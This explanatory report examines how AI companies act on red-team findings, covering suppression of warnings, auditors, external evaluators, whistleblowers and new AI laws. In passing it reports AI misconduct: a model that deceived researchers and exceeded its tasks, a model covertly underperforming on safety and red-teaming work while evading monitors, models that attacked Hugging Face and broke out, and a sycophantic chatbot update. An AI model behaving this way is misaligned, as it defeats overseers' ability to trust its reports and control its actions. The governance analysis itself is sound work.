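Managers sometimes act on bad news. In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, for securing their software, because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, June 2026) reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. That June, Anthropic released a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*). The finding about hacking ability delayed general access by about two months and changed who could use the technology and how.

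OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in the summer of 2026, after the Hugging Face attack and early signs that an upcoming model, Astra, might have a critical level of hacking ability. As of 18 August, its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold. OpenAI wrote that the new security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). The company had planned to launch it in October. In internal tests, the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and did things beyond its assigned tasks, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). In 2025 the company had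 said that it used findings about deception mostly to track progress and that they seldom blocked a launch directly, so the decision looks like a real change.

It also fits the worked example. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month, so customers already had a strong new model and the company lost less by holding back the next one. After the Hugging Face attack, it could also expect to bear more of the cost of another incident (California sued it over the attack in November). A company without a recent release or scandal might have launched despite the same test results.

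All three decisions concerned hacking or models that acted against instructions. Such faults threaten the company's own computers and other businesses that could sue. A warning that a model is dangerously good at hacking also partly advertises the model. None of the three decisions concerned stereotypes or a chatbot that agrees with a delusion. OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic update only after it had reached users.

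### The managers' case

Critics often underestimate managers' case for shipping a product with known faults. No generative AI system withstands every attack, and many repairs reduce a risk without removing it. If any finding were enough to stop a launch, no product would launch, even one safer than those people already use.

Delay can also hurt users. Suppose the chatbot in the worked example would save its users $45 million over the two months of the repair. The delay would then cost $55 million in total, slightly more than the expected harm of $50 million, so launching would be better overall, although the users who benefit may not be the ones who get hurt. A rival may also launch a similar product with the same fault. If three-fifths of the harm would happen anyway because users went to the rival, waiting would prevent only $20 million of expected harm.

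Testers have their own biases, because they may be blamed for a harm they missed but don't lose the sales when a launch slips. Suppose a product has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $1 billion of harm, and delaying its launch would cost $10 million. The expected harm is only $1 million, but a tester might still prefer to wait. Somebody has to weigh the risk of harm against the cost of delay, and a product manager who is responsible for the whole product at least has to consider both.

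Companies also argue that they can learn some things only from real users. "You can't build the perfect product in a lab," a Microsoft vice-president, Yusuf Mehdi, told Axios in 2023. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence* quotes the remark critically and favours keeping products in the lab until companies have fully tested them and made them safe. No test can provide that much assurance. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* makes the companies' case more carefully, arguing that nobody can predict every problem from theory, so a developer has to move in small steps and measure as it goes.

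Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former policy lead, thought the same document put the burden of proof in the wrong place. Fortune (2025) quoted his complaint that it treated concerns as alarmist unless there was "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers". The worked example supports him, because a 5 percent chance of harm is far from overwhelming evidence, yet the expected harm was five times the loss from waiting.

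The argument for learning from users is strongest when a harm is mild, shows up quickly and is easy to undo. The problem with the sycophantic update showed up fairly quickly. OpenAI noticed it within days and could restore the old model in about 24 hours. But restoring the model would not have made up for the missed days of treatment if someone had stopped taking his medicine that weekend on the chatbot's advice. A company also cannot recall a stolen file or undo an attack on somebody else's servers.

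The managers are right that they must sometimes launch with a known fault, but that doesn't mean they have chosen well in any particular case, especially when most of the harm would fall on other people.

### Telling overruling from suppression

If an outsider learns that a product shipped with a fault the red team had found, they can ask whether the decision-makers saw the full finding and recorded their reasons, whether someone with no stake in the launch could have objected, and whether anyone tracked the harm afterwards.

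Strictly, overruling a finding differs from suppressing it only in that the executive deciding on release has seen it in full. That should include the testers' own wording, how often the attack worked, what they could not test, and any recommendation to wait. An executive who reads only that the team is managing the known risks has not seen the finding, even if a 40-page report is attached to the email.

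Written reasons let others check how an executive weighed a finding. If she writes that a malicious link appeared in 30 of 50 attempts, that a filter should cut this to five, and that she accepts the remainder until the next version, she evidently understood what the testers told her. A note that says "approved" could come from someone who never opened the report. Reasons written only after a scandal are weaker evidence, because the writer already knows what she has to explain.

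The manager who weighs a finding often also decides how much of it to pass on, so it matters that someone else can object. He may sincerely believe that he is correcting a mistake when he cuts a line. A reader who has the testers' draft and gains nothing from the launch can notice the cut and insist that the decision-makers see the missing line.

Whether the company tracks the problem after release shows how seriously it took the finding. A company that accepts a 5 percent risk should want to know whether the true figure is 1 percent or 20 percent. If nobody counts the complaints, the executive may have seen the finding without believing it, or may have preferred not to learn more.

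OpenAI did fairly well on these questions with its sycophantic update. It knew of the testers' unease, monitored the model after launch and reversed the decision within days. But it published its reasons only afterwards, and its account does not mention anyone without a stake in the launch who could have objected. The response to the two employees' emails was worse. The executives saw the warning and gave a reason in writing, but that reason was the schedule, and the company then learned from the victim that one of its own models had broken out.

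Outsiders still cannot tell whether the people who decided to release Google's Bard even saw the finding, because there is a dispute over what the altered risk assessment left out.

A company could pass all four tests and still make a bad decision. The executive in the worked example might read every page, write down that she expects to lose $5 million by launching and $10 million by waiting, hear an independent objection, and count the injuries carefully afterwards. She would have suppressed nothing, but other people would still bear nine-tenths of any harm.

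## Changes inside the company

In the worked example, the company launched a faulty chatbot because a delay would cost it $10 million and launching would cost only $5 million on average. A company can reduce the cost of a repair by testing earlier. If testers had found the fault while the chatbot was still being designed, and the repair had cost $2 million with no lost sales, the company would have fixed it even though it bore only a tenth of the harm. A company could also let warnings bypass the managers who want to launch, or let somebody else stop the launch. Researchers and employees have proposed all of these changes, but hardly anyone has measured whether they work.

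### Testing earlier

Ren and colleagues propose red teaming throughout development, starting with the first designs. They mainly want to reduce organisational resistance, since people have less reason to fight a finding when it takes little work to fix. They also expect coworkers to see testers as less disruptive while the system is still changing.

A tester might argue at the design stage against giving the email assistant confidential files. She would later attack a prototype, then the finished product, and repeat the attacks after each big update.

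Several responsible-AI workers told Ali and colleagues that early reviews had gone well because their suggestions could still shape the product. More often, teams consulted them after training a model and shortly before launching it, which led to a scramble. One ethics worker thought that "most of that anger could be taken away through a very early engagement".

Neither study tested this remedy. None of Ren and colleagues' interviewees described joining at the design stage, so the proposal is an inference from what went wrong later. Ali and colleagues' interviewees were comparing experiences from memory, and the teams that ask for an early review probably already care about the result and might have been just as pleasant about a late one. A company could test the remedy by randomly choosing which products get an early review, then recording how many findings lead to changes and what each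 change costs.

A few of Ali and colleagues' interviewees described companies that required an impact assessment at the start of development, rather than leaving the team to ask for one. If the assessment classed a product as a "sensitive use", a committee had to review and approve it. The interviewees mostly liked this. They had mixed feelings about checklists, which may change nothing by themselves but can bring a product to an expert's attention. Many wanted ethics reviews to become as routine as privacy and security reviews, although earlier research had found that even those rely on individual employees who champion them.

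Involving testers early also has drawbacks. A tester who has spent six months helping to design a product has a stake in it and may come to share the developers' assumptions about which parts are safe. A manager can also use an early approval as an excuse to skip the final test. Assigning the final test to people who took no part in the early reviews would help with both problems, but a small red team, such as one made up of four part-time interns, can't easily be split this way.

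### Meeting users

Ren and colleagues also want testers to take part in user research, because so few of their interviewees could say whom they were protecting. A tester of a homework assistant could watch ten children use it, ask them afterwards what they had learned, and turn their misunderstandings into test questions. The product manager would also find a recording of a confused child harder to dismiss than a tester's guess about children.

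They want this research to include malicious users as well as vulnerable ones. They write that work on responsible AI has largely overlooked malicious users because it often assumes that people mean well.

The study's best evidence for user research comes from an AI therapy company that shortened its questionnaires after users became impatient or anxious. This is one engineer's account of a fairly mild problem, and it doesn't show that user research would uncover a serious harm that testers had missed.

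Some harms are also too dangerous to study directly. A company can't let a chatbot agree with the delusions of someone in crisis to see what happens. It would have to interview people who have recovered, or their families, and build tests from what they remember. A company that recruits through its own app will hear mostly from people who like the app enough to keep using it. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that user research also adds to the emotional load on testers who already find the work distressing.

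### Internal auditors

Early testing doesn't help if a manager deletes the finding. In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, Schuett (2022) suggested that AI companies divide responsibility for risk in a way that is common in banking and other industries. The people who build and run a product manage its risks day to day. Specialists in risk and compliance advise them and check their work, and a central red team would fit in this group. Internal auditors examine whether everyone else is managing risk properly, and they report to the board of directors.

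*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) argued that companies building the most capable models should hire internal auditors, which none of them seemed to have done. Auditors could give the board a more accurate picture of the risks and give whistleblowers someone to approach. The paper adds that the first company to hire them would probably get most of the publicity. That might encourage companies to do so, but a weak audit team could earn about as much publicity as a strong one.

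An auditor of the image generator could pick 20 findings from the testers' logs and follow each through the written report to the summary that executives read. If the testers recorded that the boss was a man in 46 of 50 pictures, and the summary mentions only "some variation in outputs", she would ask who changed it and why. She only has to establish whether the people who made the launch decision knew about the bias, not whether it was serious enough to justify a delay.

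Schuett left open how a company would set this up. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) considers what auditors should examine, how much technical information they need, whether they should come from inside or outside the company, and how often they should audit. Auditors who can't see raw test results have to trust the summaries they are supposed to check. Outsiders are more independent, but hiring them exposes company secrets to more people. An annual audit may come after several launches, while an audit before every launch would slow the company down.

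The case for auditors rests mostly on other industries, where their record is mixed. In 2013 a British parliamentary commission on banking standards concluded that the three lines of defence appeared to have promoted "a wholly misplaced sense of security". Banks had the right departments, but responsibility had become blurred between them. An AI company could make the same mistake if product managers assumed that catching harms was the auditors' job.

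### A second channel for warnings

In the earlier calculation, four managers who each passed on 80 percent of warnings let about 41 in 100 reach the executive. Now let testers also send their warnings to an auditor, who gets them to the executive half the time. Of 100 warnings, the managers would stop about 59. The auditor would rescue half of those, so about 70 would arrive:

1 − (1 − 0.8⁴) × (1 − 0.5) ≈ 0.70

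Even an unreliable second channel therefore makes a big difference. Without it, each of the four managers would have to pass on almost 92 percent of warnings, instead of 80, to get the same result.

The calculation assumes that the auditor's failures are unrelated to the managers'. If she delivers only uncontroversial warnings, including all those the managers would have passed on anyway, the total rises from 41 to just 50. This could happen if her bonus depends on the same launch.

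The gain also shrinks if both channels end with the same executive. If she ignores half of the warnings she receives from either channel, about 20 of the 100 warnings would have any effect without the auditor, and about 35 would with the auditor. If the auditor instead took warnings to a board committee that independently acted on half of them, about 40 would have an effect. The extra five matter more than they seem to, because they include warnings that the executive had seen and rejected.

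A second channel can bring an executive more reports than she can read. In the earlier example of 1,000 reports, ten of them serious, good managers would send the executive about eight serious reports and 62 false alarms. If an auditor also forwarded half of all reports without checking them, she would get nine serious reports and more than 500 false alarms, but she has time to read only 20. The company would have to reserve the channel for findings that a tester thinks should delay a launch, or hire an auditor who knows enough to sort the reports.

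An auditor who knows the system well may be hard to find, because the people who understand a system best usually work on it. The Defense Science Board proposed that military red teams combine close contact with independence. An AI company could do this by letting testers work beside the developers every day while someone outside the product group sets the testers' budget and writes their appraisals. The testers would know the system, and the product manager could not punish them for a bad result.

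Reporting lines can also change quickly. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and had given the work to senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI denied this and said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to the head of safety. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, noted that nobody disputed the division of responsibility by subject, but objected that no single team now had an overview of all the risks. The arrangement might still work well, since a biologist is a better judge of biological risks than a generalist. But if all the leaders report to one person, they need another way to get a warning to the board when she rejects it.

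### Who can stop a launch

A company may hear a warning and still launch on schedule. Some of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed therefore wanted the authority to require changes before a launch, which they rarely had. One advocate interviewed by Duran and colleagues said that a review committee at their company set a minimum standard and "you cannot ship" without meeting it. Others found that a written policy saved them from arguing every case anew. One said that policy, like a hammer, works better when used gently at first than when used on everything.

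OpenAI has published unusually detailed rules for handling the most serious risks. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. OpenAI's leaders also choose the group's members and chair. They can make decisions without the group, so it cannot "filibuster". A board committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision.

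Anthropic and Google DeepMind assigned authority over safety decisions differently in policies from about the same period. Anthropic's October 2024 policy had the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" decide jointly whether to proceed, and they had to share their decision with the board before going ahead. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework had internal councils approve the company's response to a dangerous capability. Under both policies, the decision-makers worked for the company that wanted to launch. Both companies have since revised these documents. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists internal and external oversight among developers' commonly stated intentions, but stating that intention does not give anyone the power to stop a launch.

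Employees have some rights under these policies. OpenAI's staff can report a suspected breach of the framework, and they can ask for a summary of the test results and of the advisory group's recommendation, with limits on highly sensitive information. A tester could check whether the summary includes her finding. Anthropic's 2024 policy let staff report breaches anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and promised a way to take complaints about that officer to the board. But a channel for reporting breaches is little use to someone who thinks a decision is wrong even though it follows the rules. OpenAI's rules allow a chief executive to read the whole finding and launch anyway, and they don't give the tester a right to appeal to the board.

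In May 2026 OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet new laws. Under it, the company does not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless further measures reduce it. The company must also record why it finds the risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that reasoning. This is an improvement on a note that says "approved". But the new document refers to the older one for the details of who decides, and OpenAI (2026) called the older one "the foundation" of its approach, so the same leaders judge what counts as acceptable.

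The rules also cover only a narrow set of harms. The Preparedness Framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself. The newer document adds large-scale manipulation, such as election interference, and loss of control over a model. Under either document, a chatbot that tells a man to stay off his medicine would probably not reach the Safety Advisory Group, and an image generator that draws nearly every boss as a man certainly wouldn't.

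Even for the harms they cover, rules can fall behind the models. In April 2025 OpenAI expected to update its framework before any of its models reached the "Critical" level of danger. It was still rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had reached that level for hacking, and still linked to the April 2025 update. However, the old rules already called for stronger safeguards at the Critical level, including during development.

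Later that September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Someone would then have to weigh the risks months before a launch, which could catch dangers that a release review misses, such as the unreleased models that attacked Hugging Face. But OpenAI described the guidelines as initial and was still working on a framework to put them into practice.

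Formal authority can also fail if leaders appoint agreeable advisers or give them too little time to read the results. The Safety Advisory Group had been warned that it would have too little time with GPT-4o. Testers with a veto would be too ready to block launches, since they don't lose the sales when a launch slips. A compromise would be to delay the launch automatically for five days if an adviser objects, while the board's committee reads the finding and decides. In the worked example, two months of delay cost $4 million in sales, so five days would cost about $330,000, which is small compared with the fault's expected harm of $50 million.

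### Presenting harm as poor quality

Employees without formal authority have to persuade people. One interviewee in Ali and colleagues' study told product teams that she was there to help them make a better product. Some advocates in Duran and colleagues' study argued that customers trust a responsible product more, which gives it an advantage over competitors. Another advocate looked for things a team had already done right. If a team had decided not to run AI on confidential emails, she pointed out that this was already a responsible-AI measure, so the next one seemed less like extra work.

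This approach deals with the suspicion that testers want to block the product, and it needs no reorganisation. The evidence for it comes from people describing their own successes. Duran and colleagues catalogued the methods but did not compare teams that heard an argument about quality with teams that heard one about harm.

The argument works best when the person harmed is also the customer. If an email assistant shows its users malicious links, they will complain and may leave. But a company can improve its product for customers by making it worse for others. Microsoft's red team built an automated scam caller from a language model, and a scammer who bought such a tool would value it more the more convincingly it lied.

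Customers can also like what harms them. When OpenAI tested its sycophantic update of GPT-4o, users seemed to prefer it, so a tester who had defined quality as whatever users prefer would have had to support the launch. Appealing to quality also doesn't help when the right answer is to leave AI out. Several of Ali and colleagues' interviewees described a feature where the solution was to do without a model rather than correct it, which is hard to present as an improvement to the same product.

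Product teams often ask for a number, and some advocates would like one too. One interviewee had been advised that everything would change if the chief executive made ethics or fairness one of the company's main measures of success. It might, because employees' careers depend on those measures. But when another interviewee recommended tools for measuring fairness, engineers asked him whether the threshold was 80 or 85 percent, and often there was no good answer. Any number he picked could have become another pass mark. In Duran and colleagues' study, an advocate's boss wanted to know how much carbon a piece of research would remove, which the advocate called "an impossible ask".

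Persuasion also depends on a few people who may tire of it. One advocate concentrated on colleagues who cared, because working with those who didn't was so draining. As a result, the most careless teams get the least attention. Many teams may never hear the argument. Ali and colleagues contacted ten product managers they knew at large technology companies. Six replied, and only one of them had heard of a responsible-AI team at their company.

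### Automated red teaming

Software could relieve the shortage of testers. A program can send a chatbot the same question 3,000 times overnight, without the distress that reading the answers can cause a human tester. Ren and colleagues also suggest that partly automated tools could help testers put their findings in terms that managers value. A manager may find it harder to dismiss a failure rate from 3,000 attempts than one alarming conversation.

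But 11 of the 15 testers who hoped for such tools did not rely on the existing ones, which some testers said were inaccurate, performed poorly or did not suit their needs. The social media tester believed that recognising harmful content often required human thought and feeling.

Those complaints are out of date for security faults. According to OpenAI, by September 2026 Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. But somebody still has to tell the program what to look for when the harm depends on the user, such as a cheerful comment under funeral photographs. One university researcher wanted experts from many fields to supply the first examples and principles. Another pointed out that people have to label disturbing material to train the tools meant to spare them from it.

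Managers still influence what gets tested when red teaming is automated. If a manager leaves gender bias out of the program's instructions, it may run a million tests without looking for it, and there may be no tester left to point out the omission. A company also can't assume that the program will perform as well as it can. In November 2026 OpenAI reported, in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, that GPT-6 Astra completed about 10 percent of graded items when researchers framed the work as safety research, against about 16 percent when they framed it as capabilities research. The tasks on which it covertly underperformed included red teaming, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour, according to Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks*. A company that relies on such a model could plant known faults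 to check whether the model finds them, and should repeat the check whenever it changes the model.

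## Routes outside the company

An internal auditor or a board committee can challenge a product manager, but both belong to the organisation that wants to launch. In the earlier example, a tester reported a malicious link in 30 of 50 attempts, and managers reworded her report until the executive read only that the team was managing the known risks. An outsider who reads that last version knows no more than the executive, and has to see the original report or repeat the test to learn what she found. Few existing laws and agreements guarantee outsiders access to the report or the chance to repeat the test.

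### Testers who need an invitation

Organisations such as METR, Apollo Research and EquiStamp evaluate AI models from outside the companies that build them, sometimes before release. No product manager appraises their staff, but they can't examine an unreleased model unless its maker gives them access. In July 2026, shortly after the attack on Hugging Face became public, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some evaluators had only days to study a model, down from weeks, and that they often shared a single connection with other testers and quickly reached its request limit.

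Such limits matter because a tester may need about 3,000 attempts to find an answer that a model gives once in a thousand times. Suppose five groups equally share a connection that allows 1,000 requests a day. Each group gets 200, so 3,000 attempts would take 15 days. If the company allows only five days, a tester who tests nothing else has a 63 percent chance of seeing the answer.

Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that companies give evaluators access to their models voluntarily and "you have to stay on their good side". An evaluator that publishes a harsh report may not get to see the next model, so it has a reason to soften a finding before anyone at the company reads it. Chan was describing a pressure, and the article names no evaluator that softened a finding because of it.

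Refusing payment only partly solves the problem. METR has said that it takes no fees from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has accepted free access and computing credits. In its August 2025 report on GPT-5, METR disclosed that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the text. OpenAI had a legitimate reason to check for secrets, because METR had seen confidential material, including some of the model's reasoning, but readers can't tell whether the check removed anything else.

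Good tests are also expensive. A client asked EquiStamp for a harder version of a popular hacking test, in which models would have to exploit serious unpublished flaws. EquiStamp's chief executive said that a single such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and that he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. Ten flaws could cost up to $1 million. An AI company could afford that more easily than a small evaluator, but may then want a say in what the test covers.

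Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, wants outsiders to test models during training, because a model can do harm before its release. Such testing would have been useful before the attack on Hugging Face. But companies would have to admit outsiders when their models are most secret, so it depends even more on the companies' goodwill.

Governments can require companies to share what their testers find. Singh and colleagues note that the Biden administration's 2023 executive order told developers of foundation models, the large models behind most chatbots, to red-team their models and share the results. Even while the order was in force, the company chose who wrote up the results, so a manager could have softened a finding before the government saw it. Singh and colleagues also discuss public oversight of what happens to findings, which matters because volunteers at a hacking conference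 cannot make a company fix the faults they find.

### Auditors the factories could not choose

An evaluator would have less reason to please a company that could not choose or dismiss it. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested this idea on factories in the Indian state of Gujarat.

Since 1996, plants there with a high potential for pollution had been required to submit yearly audits of their emissions, by auditors they hired and paid themselves. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor who filed false readings. But plants and auditors said that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, about $200, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees. At the lower price, an auditor could hardly have taken all the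 measurements.

The researchers studied 473 plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat for two years. They randomly chose 233 for new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones. Each plant under the new rules had to use an auditor the researchers picked at random. In the first year, the auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, regardless of the findings. Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the colleges' earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the worst quarter earned 35,000.

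Under the old rules, 29 percent of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, and many of the false figures fell just below it. Auditors working under the new rules were 80 percent less likely to make such a false report. The plants also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary), and the dirtiest plants improved the most.

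Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. These firms reported more truthfully on the plants that couldn't choose them, so the improvement didn't come only from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

Checking only a fifth of the readings can still guard against repeated falsification. If each reading has a one-in-five chance of being checked, an auditor who falsifies ten has an 89 percent chance of having at least one of them checked (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

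The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. Without checks, an auditor could take both the higher fee and a bribe, and if auditors weren't randomly assigned, a reputation for leniency would still bring them customers.

### From chimneys to chatbots

A similar scheme for AI might have every large developer pay into a common fund. A public body would pick an evaluator for each new model at random, and a second evaluator would repeat a fifth of the tests. If the first reported the malicious link in five of 50 attempts and the second saw it in 30, somebody would have to explain the difference. Both would test the model itself, so their results wouldn't depend on what a manager had cut from the company's own report.

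The scheme would work less well for harms that people dispute. A factory's emissions have a legal limit and a standard method of measurement, whereas two honest evaluators may disagree about whether a chatbot's reply to a distressed man was harmful. Companies also update their models often, so the second evaluator would need access to the same version as the first.

Gujarat also had 42 audit firms to draw from in the first year. Far fewer organisations can test the most capable AI models, and a random draw among three or four might often pick one that hopes to work for the company later.

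The regulator's power matters too. Gujarat's regulator could close a plant or cut off its electricity, and Duflo and colleagues think plants reduced their pollution because they expected the regulator to receive more reliable reports. An AI company that faces no penalty could ignore an honest report. Duflo and colleagues also warn that their results may not apply to other industries. Still, none of the remedies proposed for AI red teaming has been tested nearly as well.

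### Faults that strangers find

Once a product is public, anyone can test it without an invitation, but the company's terms of service may forbid such testing. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues pointed out that rules against misuse also deter honest researchers. Someone who studies whether a chatbot gives dangerous instructions has to ask for them, and the company could then close her account or threaten to sue.

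The paper asks companies to make two promises to people who test in good faith and follow the company's rules for disclosing faults. The legal safe harbour is a promise not to sue them for this testing, and the technical safe harbour is a promise not to suspend their accounts for it. Researchers need both, because a promise not to sue is of little use to someone who loses access halfway through a study. Criminals could pose as researchers, so the paper suggests that independent bodies such as universities vouch for genuine researchers. That would also prevent a company from choosing its own critics, though it might favour people who already have university connections.

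*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), also by Longpre and colleagues, proposes a standard form for reporting flaws and asks companies to accept reports about many kinds of harm as well as security holes. It calls for a shared system to send each report to everyone it may concern, since an attack that works on one company's model often works on another's.

A manager could still play down such a report within one company but couldn't alter the copies held by the researcher and other companies. A publication deadline adds pressure. In 2023 researchers found that asking ChatGPT to repeat a word forever could make it reveal people's contact details from its training data. They told OpenAI at the end of August and published their finding 90 days later.

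These proposals mostly help after release, when users may already have encountered the fault. They also don't reveal whether the company's red team found it first. An outsider who discovers that the image generator nearly always draws bosses as men can't tell whether nobody tested for this, a manager suppressed the result, or an executive saw it and launched anyway.

### The engineer who wrote to the regulator

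The university testers in China who took findings to regulators were usually testing somebody else's product. Company testers have more to lose because they are testing their employer's product. Ren and colleagues cite earlier research that found organisations have strong reasons not to disclose red-teaming results, which could damage their reputation.

Shane Jones, an engineering manager at Microsoft, wrote to a regulator about the company's image generator, Copilot Designer. He did not work on the product but began testing it in his spare time in late 2023. According to CNBC, it produced sexualised images of women in violent scenes, teenagers with assault rifles, and monsters in response to prompts about abortion rights. He reported his concerns inside Microsoft, which referred him to OpenAI, the maker of the underlying model, DALL-E 3. After hearing nothing back, he posted an open letter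 on LinkedIn urging OpenAI's board to withdraw the model. Microsoft's lawyers told him to delete the letter, and he did.

In January 2024 he wrote to US senators. On 6 March he wrote to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, and to Microsoft's board. He told the FTC that he had repeatedly asked Microsoft to withdraw the product until it had better safeguards. He also wanted the company to warn users about the images and change the app's rating, which described it as suitable for everyone. In his letter to the board, he asked for an independent review of how Microsoft handled reports of AI incidents.

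Microsoft replied that it was committed to addressing employees' concerns and encouraged them to use its "robust internal reporting channels", which Jones had already done. In January, Microsoft and OpenAI had said that a technique he reported did not get past their safety filters. The violent and sexual images were harder to dispute, because CNBC's reporters could enter similar prompts and look at the results.

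Within days of the letters, Microsoft blocked several of the prompts CNBC had tried, including "pro choice" and "four twenty". Publicity evidently led to changes that three months of internal reports had not. But much of the change was another list of banned words, and CNBC found that the prompt "car accident" still produced disturbing pictures.

Jones had an advantage that many red teamers lack. The product was already public, so the regulator could check his claims without confidential documents. A tester who wants to warn a regulator about an unreleased model may have to disclose material she has promised to keep secret.

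### Who may speak

A non-disclosure agreement can make a tester think she may not talk to anybody. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, or risk losing shares they had already earned. The company then released former employees from the promise and said it had never taken anyone's shares. That July, according to the Washington Post, whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's agreements could also discourage staff from going to regulators. OpenAI said its policies protected employees' right to do so.

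In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protection is too narrow because it focuses on illegal conduct, while many AI risks arise from legal conduct. Jones's case is an example, since it may be legal to sell an image generator that produces frightening pictures.

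California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, partly fills this gap. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They may not use a contract to stop certain employees from warning the state's attorney general or a federal authority, or punish those who do. An employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company is creating a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the act. Because the act forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, a tester could report a public statement that contradicts her results.

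The law also requires the largest developers to let these employees report anonymously inside the company. The company has to update the employee every month on its investigation and share the reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. This lets a tester's concern reach them without going through her managers. A model could still launch before they see the report, since they might wait up to a quarter for it and OpenAI tested GPT-4o in a week.

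But SB 53 protects only employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That probably includes a member of a central red team who tests for hacking, but not an engineer like Jones, who tests a product in his own time, or the contractors who paused the weather sensors. The law also defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A chatbot that persuades 60 people to stop taking their medicine, each in a separate conversation, might not count. California's general whistleblower law covers more employees, but mainly when they report a breach of the law.

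### What companies have to report

SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a safety framework. All the developers it covers must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to report such incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The act applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the penalty for a first violation is up to $1 million. In the worked example, the company would lose ten times that amount by delaying its launch.

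A faster report helps officials respond, but in both states the company writes it. A reporting rule triggered by an incident also does little to reveal a finding that a manager softened before launch, because the harm may not have happened yet. If an incident does follow, officials can ask what the testers knew.

Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. It is the first state law to do so, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Like an internal auditor, an independent auditor could compare the testers' logs with the summary that executives read, but her career wouldn't depend on the company. She would still depend on it for fees if it chose and paid her, as in the arrangement that failed in Gujarat.

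The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives a regulator more information before a model is released. Companies can follow the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those that sign its safety chapter agree to have independent outsiders evaluate models that pose the most serious risks, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or no qualified evaluator is available. They normally send the European Commission's AI Office a report before release and include any available reports by the outside evaluators, subject to confidentiality.

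The AI Office can therefore compare the company's report with the evaluator's. If the company described the malicious link as a remaining risk and the evaluator wrote that it appeared in 30 of 50 attempts, an attentive official would notice the discrepancy. But the official would not necessarily see what the company's red team had written. Signing the Code of Practice is voluntary, and Meta declined, although the AI Act still applies to it. The AI Office also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers in November 2025, so a tester could send it what the report left out.

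### The White House accord

The US federal government has relied on voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord on AI safety. According to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), each company agreed to set up internal controls and have an "independent external auditor" assess whether they work. A committee of the company's board would then evaluate the internal and external auditors' reports. The accord left open the possibility of making these steps law.

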